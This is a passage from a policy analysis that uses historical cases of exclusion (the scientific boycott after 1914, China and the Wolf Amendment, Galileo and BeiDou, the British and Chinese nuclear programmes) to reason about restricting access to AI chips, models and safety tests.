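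Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on the other camp, published an estimated 55% less than they would have had they relied only on leading research from home. Affected scientists also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and coined fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists above the median productivity as among those below it.

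Losing access to the very best research did the most harm. When Iaria and colleagues defined leading work as the top 3% of papers instead of the top 1%, the estimated effect was less than half as large. Scientists who had depended on research from the enemy camp still had not recovered their relative output by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

War could have reduced output in other ways, for instance by taking away students or diverting chemists to weapons. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they compared scientists in the same field, camp and year, and when they left out chemistry. But their yearly estimates show relative output falling sharply once the war began and staying low through the boycott, so it is hard to tell how much of the later loss the boycott caused. The estimated loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on enemy research as for those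 who had relied on allied research, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why losing a product differs from losing knowledge

The blockade helped French spinners by removing a competitor. They already had designs, some trained workers and customers who needed yarn. New firms could enter easily because machines were cheap, with an early jenny costing about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. British mills suffered when they lost cotton they needed, but they kept the world's best machine makers and could buy another kind of cotton. Scientists had no such alternative, because a biochemist who didn't know about a discovery in Berlin could not get a substitute for it elsewhere.

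French history before the blockade also suggests that these two kinds of loss have different effects. For years Britain tried to keep machines and skilled workers from France while selling it yarn, and French spinning stayed small. The ban on machines continued during the blockade, but the supply of British yarn fell, and only then did mechanised spinning spread quickly. If Britain had also stopped the spies and emigrating engineers, higher yarn prices might have had much less effect.

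Iaria and colleagues also cite earlier research on a case in which access to foreign knowledge increased. After the war, the United States licensed German patents to American firms, and American inventors went on to patent more in the 1930s, as one would expect if access to foreign knowledge helps people produce their own.

More recent studies fit the same distinction. Manufacturers in Alfaro and colleagues' rare-earth study adapted much as British inventors did, whereas Goldberg and colleagues' findings suggest that an excluded chip industry would lose knowledge as well as competitors.

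The three historical studies measure different things, though. More spindles don't necessarily make a country richer, and fewer papers don't necessarily weaken its industry. Each study also compares groups within the affected countries, so none shows how a whole country would have fared had it kept its access. France is also an awkward example of exclusion because its own ruler shut out British goods.

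### Which AI resources are like yarn, and which are like research

The same AI resource can compete with one firm's products and be a necessary input for another firm. Advanced American chips compete with Chinese ones, so blocking their sale gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, just as the blockade gave French spinners more customers. For Chinese AI developers, the chips are an input, and losing them is more like losing American cotton. Studies of Chinese firms under US controls therefore need to distinguish chipmakers from chip users.

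| AI resource | Who loses access | Closest historical case | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Customers of a home chipmaker | British yarn in France | They buy from the home chipmaker, at first at a higher price or lower quality |
| Advanced chips or computing time | An AI developer | American cotton in Britain | It adapts its methods to other chips or uses fewer |
| A hosted model | Companies that use it | British yarn in France | They switch to a home-built or open-weight model |
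| Unpublished training methods | An AI developer | Foreign research after 1914 | It hires people who know them or repeats the experiments |
| Restricted tests for dangerous capabilities | A government testing institute | Foreign research after 1914 | It designs its own tests, with no way to compare results |
| Published papers | Nobody, in most cases | None | Researchers keep reading them |

Hosted models are hard to place in the table because most customers use them as a finished product, but a developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. For that developer, losing access removes a source of knowledge as well as a competitor. French spinners could study British yarn too, but they could learn much less from it about how to build the machine that spun it.

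Hundreds of small investors could each afford a few machines to spin yarn, but a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, so an excluded country may have the designs and the customers and still be unable to pay for production. Juhász also advises caution about using the French result to argue for protection today. Comments published by the American Economic Association quote Juhász as noting that multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily, and that the argument for protecting a new industry works only for countries behind the technological frontier. The French case therefore applies better to China's chipmakers, which are well behind the leaders, than to its model developers, which are closer.

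The comparison with the scientific boycott is weakest for research that anyone can read. A laboratory in Beijing can download a new paper the day it appears, while Harvard once waited more than a year for a German journal. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main obstacle to access today is finding the important work among millions of papers. Conferences and personal contacts help with that, so researchers who can't attend may still lose something. They probably lose far less than American biochemists did in 1917.

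Companies keep many details of their newest training methods secret, and developers may want these details more than any other knowledge. But joining a shared institution would not usually reveal them. Members of the Network, for example, do not receive the training methods of one another's companies, so a country outside it misses little of this knowledge. Restrictions on hiring, study visas or joint research would be more like the boycott of the 1920s.

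Testing methods are more like the research that scientists lost access to, because institutes share some of them only with one another. This can hurt both sides. After 1914, citations to enemy research fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among those of the Central Powers, even though the Allies organised the boycott. If Chinese testers find a dangerous behaviour and don't publish it, the Network's members may learn of it late.

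## China's space station and satellite navigation system after exclusion

In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from cooperating directly with China in most cases. Ten years later China launched the core of its own space station, Tiangong. China had also agreed to help fund Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, but the EU kept China out of the bodies that ran it. China later expanded its own system, BeiDou, to cover the whole world.

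China chose to build its own space station and navigation system well before either exclusion, so exclusion can explain at most how and when it built them. Critics of exclusion nonetheless often cite these cases. At a 2021 event recorded in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021), the space analyst Makena Young argued that leaving China out of American-led missions had almost propelled it to create rival ones.

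### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

The 2011 restriction is a short passage in the law that funds NASA. It is named after Frank Wolf, the congressman who then chaired the subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget. *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* (Hung, 2022) explains that the restriction bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on any bilateral programme, policy or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites, unless a new law specifically allows it. Congress has renewed the ban every year and added the National Space Council, a White House body, to the agencies it covers.

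Later versions let an agency go ahead with an activity if it consults the FBI and certifies that the activity won't pass China any technology or data that matters to national or economic security, and won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found directly responsible for human rights abuses. Congress must receive the certificate at least 30 days in advance. NASA used this exception to let American scientists apply to study lunar samples from a Chinese mission.

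The Wolf Amendment does not cover multilateral meetings, private companies or other government agencies. NASA initially applied it too broadly. In 2013 the agency turned Chinese researchers away from an astronomy conference in California, and several prominent scientists boycotted the event. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the amendment, told NASA in a letter that it covered only bilateral meetings.

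Wolf wanted to penalise China for human rights abuses and to protect American technology. A dispute over authority also played a part. Wolf had told Charles Bolden, then the head of NASA, not to visit China, but Bolden went in 2010 on President Obama's instructions. At the 2021 event, Bolden recalled that Wolf promised to punish NASA and the White House science office for the trip.

### A station planned since the 1980s

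China's leader Deng Xiaoping abandoned the country's first attempt at human spaceflight in 1978. *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space*, a 2008 Union of Concerned Scientists briefing that draws on Chinese histories, traces the second attempt to President Reagan's 1983 speech on missile defence. Some Chinese scientists took the speech as a sign that the United States would use a military programme to pull ahead in technology generally. In 1986 four of them wrote to Deng, calling for research that would let China "claim a seat at the table of the international club". The government responded that November with Project 863, a research programme whose goals included a space station, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021).

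Opponents delayed China's space plan for years, arguing that a poor country had better uses for the money and that repeating old American and Soviet achievements would impress nobody. The Communist Party's leadership approved the plan in September 1992. Yang (2011), in *China's Manned Space*, describes its three steps: first a crewed spacecraft; then spacewalks, docking and small laboratories; and finally a station made of modules weighing about 20 tons each.

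China approved its space station plan in 1992, six years before the first module of the International Space Station (ISS) was launched. The plan was therefore not a response to being kept off the ISS, which the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run together. Kevin Pollpeter, a researcher on China's space programme, said at the 2021 event that the 1992 decision was about competing with the United States and about China's position in the world. Being outside the group of established space powers may have mattered to the planners in that general sense, but this does not show that the 2011 ban produced the station.

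The United States was already excluding China from the ISS before the Wolf Amendment gave that policy legal force in 2011. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to become the seventeenth partner in the station. A year later the Union of Concerned Scientists' briefing reported that the United States was still excluding China for fear of helping its missile programme.

The amendment came when the policy might have changed. According to Bolden, the Obama administration wanted Chinese astronauts to take part in research on the ISS, without making China a partner. NASA spent years drafting an agreement based on the one that had brought in Russia. The amendment therefore probably denied China a chance to work on the ISS as a guest. China's government had already approved construction of its own station in September 2010. Bolden's delegation climbed inside Tiangong-1, the first Chinese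 space laboratory, while engineers were still building it.

### Pace, scale, design and the choice not to join

Exclusion might still have made China build its space station faster or make it bigger. If so, it should differ from the one China had planned around the time of the amendment.

| Feature | Plan in 2010–2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | Tiangong-1, in 2011 | Launched in September 2011 |
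| Later laboratories | Tiangong-2 and Tiangong-3 | Only Tiangong-2, in 2016 |
| Station | Modules of about 20 tons | Three modules of about 20 tons |
| Permanent crew | Three | Three |
| Completion | Around 2020 | 2022 |

Work on China's space station did not visibly speed up after the amendment. China Daily's *China kicks off manned space station program* (2010), published six months before the amendment, gave a completion date of around 2020. Nanowerk (2014) reported a date about eight years away, and CGTN's *Chart of the Day* (2022) showed that the last module had still not launched in September 2022. The dates of crewed flights in *China's Human Spaceflight Program* (2021) also show no acceleration, with three flights from 2003 to 2010 and three in the next eight years. Bolden said that China was moving at the pace it had set in 2010. Nothing in the record suggests that the station would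 have slipped further without the amendment, although that is possible.

China also did not build on a larger scale than planned. Scientific American's *China Unveils Its Space Station* listed one more laboratory than China flew, and the station's modules and crew matched the plan. Yang presented that plan seven months after the amendment, but attributed the 20-ton modules to the 1992 strategy.

Exclusion is more likely to have affected the design. Bolden's delegation discussed the international docking standard with the Chinese and hoped they would adopt it so that a Chinese capsule could one day reach the ISS. China's Shenzhou spacecraft and the American Dragon still use different docking mechanisms, according to The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*. If China had expected to visit the ISS, it would have had a strong reason to make them match. The launch site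 is a simpler explanation for the station's orbit. Yang gives the orbit's tilt to the equator as 42 to 43 degrees, close to the latitude of the launch site in the Gobi Desert, and rockets can carry the most into an orbit tilted at about the latitude they launch from.

The clearest effect was that China could not use both the ISS and its own station. Its astronauts have never worked on the ISS, and the amendment blocked their most promising route there. Exclusion may also have helped the programme's supporters at home. Opponents pressed for cancellation until 1998, and in 2008 some senior figures still privately doubted the station's value. Access to the ISS would have let the doubters argue for a cheaper alternative. This effect is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced a decision.

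Hung reaches a similar view, although the article's title suggests otherwise. Hung calls the amendment a stimulus with a minor role in the pace of Chinese progress, because China had followed its own plan since 1992 and Tiangong-1 flew only five months after the amendment, too soon for the law to have sped it up much. Hung still warns in the conclusion that exclusion will force China to develop its own programmes, but the dates support the claim of a minor role better than they support this warning.

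### The argument over repeal

In Hart, Cheng and Weeden's *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (2025), the space executive Dan Hart argues for repealing the law and the China analyst Dean Cheng argues for keeping it. Hart says that the amendment neither improved human rights nor slowed China, and that it strengthened China's resolve to build an independent station. He thinks export controls already protect American technology, so the law mainly adds paperwork and discourages NASA managers from proposing joint projects. He opposes unilateral repeal, and proposes that the two governments first agree on modest steps, such as rescue arrangements and exchanges of scientific data, after which Congress would drop the ban.

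Cheng replies that the station was part of the 1992 programme and that no American policy could have discouraged it, so the law should not be judged by whether it slowed China. The army staffs China's space facilities and a senior officer heads the crewed programme, so working with that programme means working with the army. Cheng also doubts that joint missions improve relations. The ISS partnership with Russia followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the joint American-Soviet flight of 1975 followed a thaw between the two governments. Hart answers that leaders negotiated the 1975 flight in the middle of a dangerous Cold War.

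The two agree that the United States could not have kept China from becoming a space power, but disagree about the value of the contact that the law prevents. Cheng's evidence about the army's role is a good reason to limit what NASA shares, but it matters less for talks about rescue, which require both sides to exchange little more than the dimensions of a docking port.

A compromise would be to keep the law but relax it. The Space Review reported in 2019 that Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, suggested naming areas where cooperation could go ahead. Congress has shown little interest in either course.

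### From partner in Galileo to rival

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. In 2003 China agreed to join Galileo, the European Union's alternative to the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* puts China's promised contribution at €200 million, while *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) gives at least €230 million.

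China became a partner in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which negotiated the project's partnerships, and several Chinese staff worked at its Brussels office. China had no access to the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for European governments. In June 2006 SpaceNews reported growing agreement among European transport ministers that China could not join the Supervisory Authority, which was about to take ownership of the system. By 2007 China had no part in major decisions. Inside GNSS attributes this to security worries and to the collapse of a plan to finance Galileo partly with private money. The United States had also objected to China's role. A representative of a Chinese state space company later told a meeting in Brussels that China had been invited and then uninvited.

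BeiDou was already operating when China joined Galileo. Millner, Maksim and Huhmann (2022), in *BeiDou*, date the decision to build it to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996, when a GPS disruption caused the Chinese army to lose track of missiles it had fired. China launched the first satellites in 2000, and a government white paper that year made an independent navigation system a priority. Russia agreed the same year to let China use GLONASS, even for guided weapons. China kept building BeiDou, which suggests it valued owning a system for its own sake.

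The early BeiDou had only three satellites by 2003 and was far less accurate than Galileo was meant to be. Exclusion might therefore have caused its expansion into a global system, but the timing makes this uncertain. Chinese officials told the Europeans about the expansion in the weeks before the ministers met in June 2006, and China had by then ordered clocks for what looked like a constellation of 21 satellites. China had started planning before Europe settled China's status, although it had known for years that it would not have access to the secure signal.

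China had said that it might place BeiDou's military signal on the same frequencies as Galileo's secure signal. Several European officials suspected that it was using this threat to bargain for access to the secure signal. Dinerman argued in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, a 2006 commentary, that China had no good reason to accept a minor role once Europe refused it full membership. China may also have been hedging, and all three explanations fit the dates.

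Exclusion could more easily have influenced China's choice of customers for BeiDou. In June 2006 China assured the Europeans that the new system was military and would not affect China's part in Galileo, which was commercial. In November its state news agency announced that BeiDou would offer ordinary users an open service from 2008, accurate to ten metres, which made it a commercial competitor to Galileo. The ministers' debate came between the two statements and may have contributed to the change. But a Chinese legislator had already named a domestic navigation industry as a national goal at a meeting that June, so the plan to serve civilians probably predated the debate.

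BeiDou's development, like the station's, shows little sign of having sped up after exclusion. China completed the second generation in 2012, four years after open service was due to start, and it covered only Asia and the Pacific. Global service began in 2018, and China launched the last satellite in June 2020.

### What China gained as a partner

Navigation satellites need extremely accurate clocks, because a timing error of a billionth of a second makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by about 30 centimetres. While still a partner in Galileo, China ordered 18 to 20 rubidium atomic clocks from Temex Neuchâtel Time, the Swiss company making Galileo's. Its chief executive, Pascal Rochet, told SpaceNews that the Chinese clocks were about three times less accurate than the European ones. Galileo's best clocks, hydrogen masers, used technology owned by the European Space Agency, and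 Temex could not export it without the agency's permission. Dinerman wrote that China was buying masers, but Rochet was in a better position to know.

Rochet also said that about 80 Chinese scientists were working on atomic clocks and would probably match the company's rubidium clocks within three or four years. If that was right, the purchase saved China a few years at most. The purchase also did not depend on China's membership in Galileo. Swiss policy allowed the sale because China was under no relevant embargo, although working on Galileo may have made it easier for China to find the supplier.

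Millner and colleagues go further and say that taking part in Galileo gave BeiDou its technological foundation. They don't name the technologies, and the first BeiDou satellites were in orbit three years before the partnership. Chinese staff could still have learned much about signal design and project management that export licences would not record. European help also continued in other forms. *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* describes technicians in Leuven, Belgium, working through a year-end holiday to test receivers with the code for a new navigation system.

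An earlier episode gives better evidence that contact helped China. Chinese rockets often exploded in the mid-1990s, and Pollpeter puts their reliability in the low 70% range. It later rose to about 95%, which Pollpeter attributes to reforms in the Chinese space industry and to technology that American companies passed on illegally. The companies wanted cheap launches for their satellites. This transfer shows why Congress worried about cooperation, although the Wolf Amendment came too late to stop it.

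### Costs to those who excluded China

NASA lost access to information about the Chinese programme as well as a possible partner. In 2010 Bolden's delegation spent about a week in China and saw the crew capsule, the first laboratory and the desert launch site. Such visits became much harder after the amendment. Cheng points out that China's programme was always secretive and even its total budget is unknown, so the law only partly explains why Americans know so little about it.

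Exclusion harmed crew safety more directly. In November 2025, China postponed the return of three astronauts after debris apparently struck their Shenzhou-20 spacecraft. They came home on 14 November in the capsule that had brought their replacements, leaving the new crew with only a damaged spacecraft until China launched an uncrewed one about ten days later. Some people called for the American company SpaceX to help, but its Dragon capsule could not have docked with China's station. Any technical solution would have required talks between NASA and China's crewed spaceflight office, which the amendment discourages. Hart notes that a rescuer might also need matching oxygen connectors and pressure settings, which the two sides would have to agree on before an emergency.

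The US Space Force, which the amendment doesn't cover, still warns China when debris may pass close to Tiangong. NASA also cooperated with China in some scientific fields under Bolden, for example by supplying images to help a Chinese lunar mission choose its landing site. Bolden thought the law limited little apart from human spaceflight.

Europe's loss was partly military, because if BeiDou's encrypted signal shares Galileo's frequencies, nobody can jam one without jamming the other. Europe had once planned a similar overlap with the American military signal, but moved Galileo's frequencies after the United States objected. Europe had no comparable influence over China, and European officials were still calling the overlap a major security problem about five years after the ministers' debate. A European Commission official quoted in Inside GNSS said Chinese participation in other EU research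 also fell.

Europe's commercial loss is harder to judge. Europe had hoped that Chinese membership would open a large market to Galileo. Millner and colleagues report that more than 70% of Chinese smartphones used BeiDou by the end of 2019. But most phones can receive signals from several systems at once, so a phone that uses BeiDou may use Galileo too.

The United States also began controlling exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons in 1999, after a congressional investigation accused China of using information from American satellite companies to improve its missiles. Sending a satellite with American parts to a Chinese launch site now required a licence that was very hard to get. European manufacturers responded by offering satellites without American parts.

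Weeden told the Brussels meeting that the rules had hurt American industry without stopping China. In a report to Congress, the US defence and state departments accepted part of this criticism. They recommended easing the rules for communications and observation satellites to make American companies more competitive, but keeping them for navigation technology.

The rules' effect on American sales is hard to measure because European companies were improving their satellites anyway, and some customers would have chosen them without any American restrictions. The best evidence that the rules had an effect is that manufacturers built satellites without American parts, since they had little other reason to avoid components they had been using. The Chinese representative in Brussels compared the situation to buying aircraft, saying that if Boeing won't sell, China buys from Airbus.

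### Why lesser rights did not prevent a rival system

China never joined the ISS, and it joined Galileo with limited rights before losing influence there. In both cases it built its own system. The access on offer could not have replaced one, because a guest on the ISS learns little about how to build and run a station, and Galileo's open signal could not replace a secure one in wartime. Military reasons were strongest for BeiDou, because a foreign supplier could switch off the signal that guided Chinese missiles. They were weaker for the station, where national prestige counted for more, although the army ran that programme too.

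Neither case therefore shows what China would have done with full membership. It might have built its own systems anyway, as Europe built Galileo despite having access to GPS. If an AI institution let China observe its meetings but withheld its restricted tests, its offer would be much like Galileo's, and China would have similar reasons to develop its own tests.

Limited membership gave the Europeans a way to ask questions. While China was still a partner, the head of the Galileo Joint Undertaking learned of its plans for BeiDou, asked the Chinese government about them and received a not very reassuring answer. But limited membership also gave China something to resent. Weeden saw the frequency overlap as a calculated response to Europe's treatment of a paying partner. If so, offering China a place and then taking back much of its value may have caused more trouble than never inviting it.

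## Nuclear weapons programmes after partners withdrew help

The British and Chinese nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence of what happens when a close partner stops helping than China's exclusion from space programmes, because China was never a full member of those. The United States stopped sharing atomic information with Britain in 1946, a year after British scientists helped build the first bombs. The Soviet Union withdrew its help from China in 1959 and 1960, before the two countries had finished most of the plants they had planned. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and China in 1964.

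Some statistical studies find that civil nuclear aid makes a state more likely to start a weapons programme. If they are right, refusing help from the beginning may prevent some programmes from starting, even though both cases seem to show that denial fails.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

British, Canadian and American scientists developed the atomic bomb together, and Britain hoped to continue the partnership after the war. From August 1945 Prime Minister Clement Attlee pressed President Truman for cooperation, but Truman offered little beyond reassurance. A year later Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The bill had originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but the final Act, as Andrew Brown notes, made it punishable by death to pass on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information.

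*What's the Context?* (2022), a History of Government blog post by British government historians, describes the American motives. The Truman administration hoped to use its nuclear monopoly as leverage over the Soviet Union. A spy scandal in Canada had exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent, and American officials argued that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure. They also knew that Britain was the next most likely country to build a bomb, and did not think helping it served American interests.

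British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained before the Act. William Penney, who led the British weapons work, had worked on the wartime project. One of his first steps in 1947 was to write a document describing the features of the American implosion bomb, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. In such a bomb, ordinary explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Penney's team therefore began with a working design, but Britain still had to build reactors to make plutonium and a plant to extract it.

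Six ministers formally decided to build the bomb on 8 January 1947, five months after the Act. But Britain had been moving towards a bomb since well before the Act. Officials drew up contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945. That November Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him. The historian Peter Hennessy, whom the blog cites, found an "atomic bias" in the ministers' discussions from August 1945 onwards.

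The Act did strengthen the case for a British bomb. The North Atlantic alliance was still more than two years away, and the official historian Margaret Gowing judged that Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only by making one. National pride mattered too. An official later recalled the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, saying that the bomb must have "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain kept its programme after the alliance formed, which suggests that ministers wanted their own bomb and not just protection.

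The ministers who decided in January 1947 to build a British atomic bomb knew that the country's finances were desperate, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months later. Nobody can say exactly how much of that time American help would have saved. Shared information would have spared British engineers some experiments, but they would still have had to build and run the reactors.

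### How Britain regained American cooperation

Before it had its own bomb, Britain tried to resume nuclear cooperation with the United States, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1948 the two governments agreed on a limited exchange of technical information, but cooperation soon broke down. They negotiated again in the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet test, but the talks failed in 1950, the year Britain exposed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project, as a Soviet spy.

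The 1952 test did not restore the partnership either. Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon design information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that met this condition, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

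Independent success was therefore a legal requirement for readmission, but readmission came almost six years after the first British test. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 helped by making American leaders keener to pool research with their allies. It also helped that Britain was already a close military ally and that American leaders had much less to fear from a British bomb than from most others.

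### What the Soviet Union gave China

China's leader, Mao Zedong, already wanted a nuclear bomb when the Soviet Union agreed to help him build one. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the partnership using Chinese and Russian archives. Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for nuclear help in October 1954. Khrushchev advised him to concentrate on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but he needed Mao's support in a power struggle in Moscow, so he offered a small research reactor. At a meeting on 15 January 1955, the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme, and Mao said China could succeed with or without Soviet help.

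Early Soviet aid to China was officially peaceful. Soviet geologists helped look for uranium, and Soviet engineers built a heavy-water reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for physics experiments. Chinese physicists worked at a joint institute near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of its cost. China also had scientists who had trained in the West. Qian Sanqiang, one of the programme's leaders, had spent over a decade in France, according to the Nuclear Museum.

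Khrushchev offered much more help after defeating a group of rivals in June 1957 with Mao's backing. In an agreement signed that October, the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help in designing a test site. Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the nuclear programme range from 640 in Russian sources to more than 1,000 recalled by a Chinese official.

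The Soviet Union withheld some technical information from China. Its experts could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part they were responsible for. A Soviet general who trained Chinese missile crews had orders not to discuss any equipment that China had not yet received. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw the programme, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead. He had already told his missile specialists in October 1956 to prepare a programme of their own while continuing to negotiate, because he was disappointed by a Soviet offer that covered little more than training.

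### The Soviet withdrawal and the delay it caused

In the summer of 1958 China shelled an island held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. China then took months to hand over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and it arrived with a crucial part missing. Khrushchev was also negotiating with the United States and Britain over a ban on nuclear tests. The teaching model sat in sealed railway wagons under guard for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send it.

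On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter telling China that it would not send the model atomic bomb for now, because Western governments might find out and abandon the test-ban talks. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant this as a warning, since other military aid continued. But relations worsened, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had left, taking important blueprints with them.

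The timing of China's response suggests the warning made its leaders more determined. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai told the nuclear ministry that China would develop the bomb by itself within eight years. He asked the ministry to cut less urgent projects and told the rest of the economy to support it. The project's code name, 596, stood for June 1959, the month of the Soviet letter. In early 1960 scientists at the Beijing weapons institute began exploring how an atomic bomb works, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The letter may have changed the programme's priority and methods, but China had decided to acquire a bomb more than four years earlier.

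The Soviet withdrawal damaged China's programme. Of 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete in September 1960, and another nine had to stop for lack of equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not mastered the key techniques.

Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably, but they don't estimate by how many years. The Soviet letter can be used to set a rough upper limit. In it, the Soviets predicted that China would need at least two more years to produce fissionable material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. If they were right, China could not have tested a bomb before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help. It tested one on 16 October 1964, so the withdrawal set the test back by at most about three years and four months. The Soviets had a reason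 to exaggerate how far China had to go, because they were arguing that the delay would do no harm. If China was closer than they said, the setback could have been somewhat larger.

Soviet aid probably sped up China's programme more than its withdrawal slowed it, but estimates differ widely. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that they had shortened the programme by at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this claim and argues that foreign help hindered China in the long run. It relies on a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng of technology that the Soviet Union promised but failed to deliver, or described only vaguely. Such failures explain some of China's delays, but the reactor, training and equipment that did arrive could still have saved time. Shen and Xia believe that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements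 it had signed with Moscow. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) also questions the official Chinese account, in which Soviet support was so incomplete that China's scientists had to develop the bomb alone.

The Soviet Union did not resume its help with China's weapons programme after China tested a bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested before 1967, but this did not restore Soviet help either. Britain had quarrelled with the United States mainly over secrecy, whereas China and the Soviet Union had become rivals, and a successful test made China more dangerous to the Soviet Union.

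### Does civil nuclear aid spread weapons?

Britain and China were determined to have a bomb, so we can learn little from them about undecided states. Political scientists have compared many countries to look for an effect on such states. A civil nuclear programme trains engineers who could later work on weapons. Power reactors also produce plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. Civil nuclear aid may therefore make a weapons programme cheap enough to tempt a government that would never have started one from scratch.

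In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann tested this idea using civil nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries. A companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), describes a collection of more than 2,000 such agreements from 1950 to 2000. States with more agreements were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. The pattern held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that any nuclear assistance could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and urged suppliers to reconsider what they offer.

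Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the most widely available source of help, the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining and enriching uranium and processing used fuel. The agency also inspects nuclear sites to stop states from making weapons, and if this finding is right, its help with the fuel cycle makes that work harder.

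These studies can't easily separate the effect of aid from the wishes of the states that ask for it. In a data set, for example, China would appear as a country that signed nuclear agreements in the mid-1950s and pursued a bomb at about the same time, but Mao already wanted a bomb and accepted civil aid partly to get one. Controlling for wealth, rivalries and alliances removes some of this problem, but a leader's private intentions are hard to measure.

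Hymans (2011) even doubts that aid increases a state's technical ability to build weapons, and argues that civil cooperation may often subtly but seriously hold back the weapons capacity of developing countries. His argument seems implausible for China in the 1950s, when a Soviet team helped the Beijing physics institute train thousands of specialists, but few countries have received help on that scale.

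### Miller's comparison of countries with power reactors

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civil programmes increase technical ability but argues that they also bring political restraints. A state that buys reactors abroad gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch. It also depends on imported fuel and equipment, which suppliers can cut off. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

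To test the argument, Miller recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000 and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons in the following year. The table gives the annual rates. The number of programmes started is each rate multiplied by the number of observations.

| Countries compared | Observations (one country in one year) | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
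|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with nuclear energy started weapons programmes slightly less often than others if only operating reactors count. If reactors under construction count too, they started programmes more than twice as often, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. Miller ran nine statistical models, six of which controlled for such differences. Nuclear energy had no statistically significant effect in any of the nine, and its estimated effect was negative in seven. In a model that controlled for wealth and industry and counted reactors under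 construction, nuclear energy raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, whereas industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

Miller also asked how often weapons programmes succeeded. Four of the nine states with an energy programme acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there. Moving it from the second group to the first changes the success rates to 50% with an energy programme and about 29% without one.

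With only 15 programme starts, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller acknowledges this but replies that most of the estimates are small and negative, whereas the conventional view predicts a large positive effect. The results also depend heavily on individual cases. In the simplest model that counts reactors under construction, the increase is nearly statistically significant, but this result disappears if Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme, is left out.

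Miller and Fuhrmann also measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements of many kinds, including those for training and research reactors. Miller counts only power reactors, and points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Both could be right if training and research equipment make a bomb easier to build, while a power programme also makes a state easier to watch and punish.

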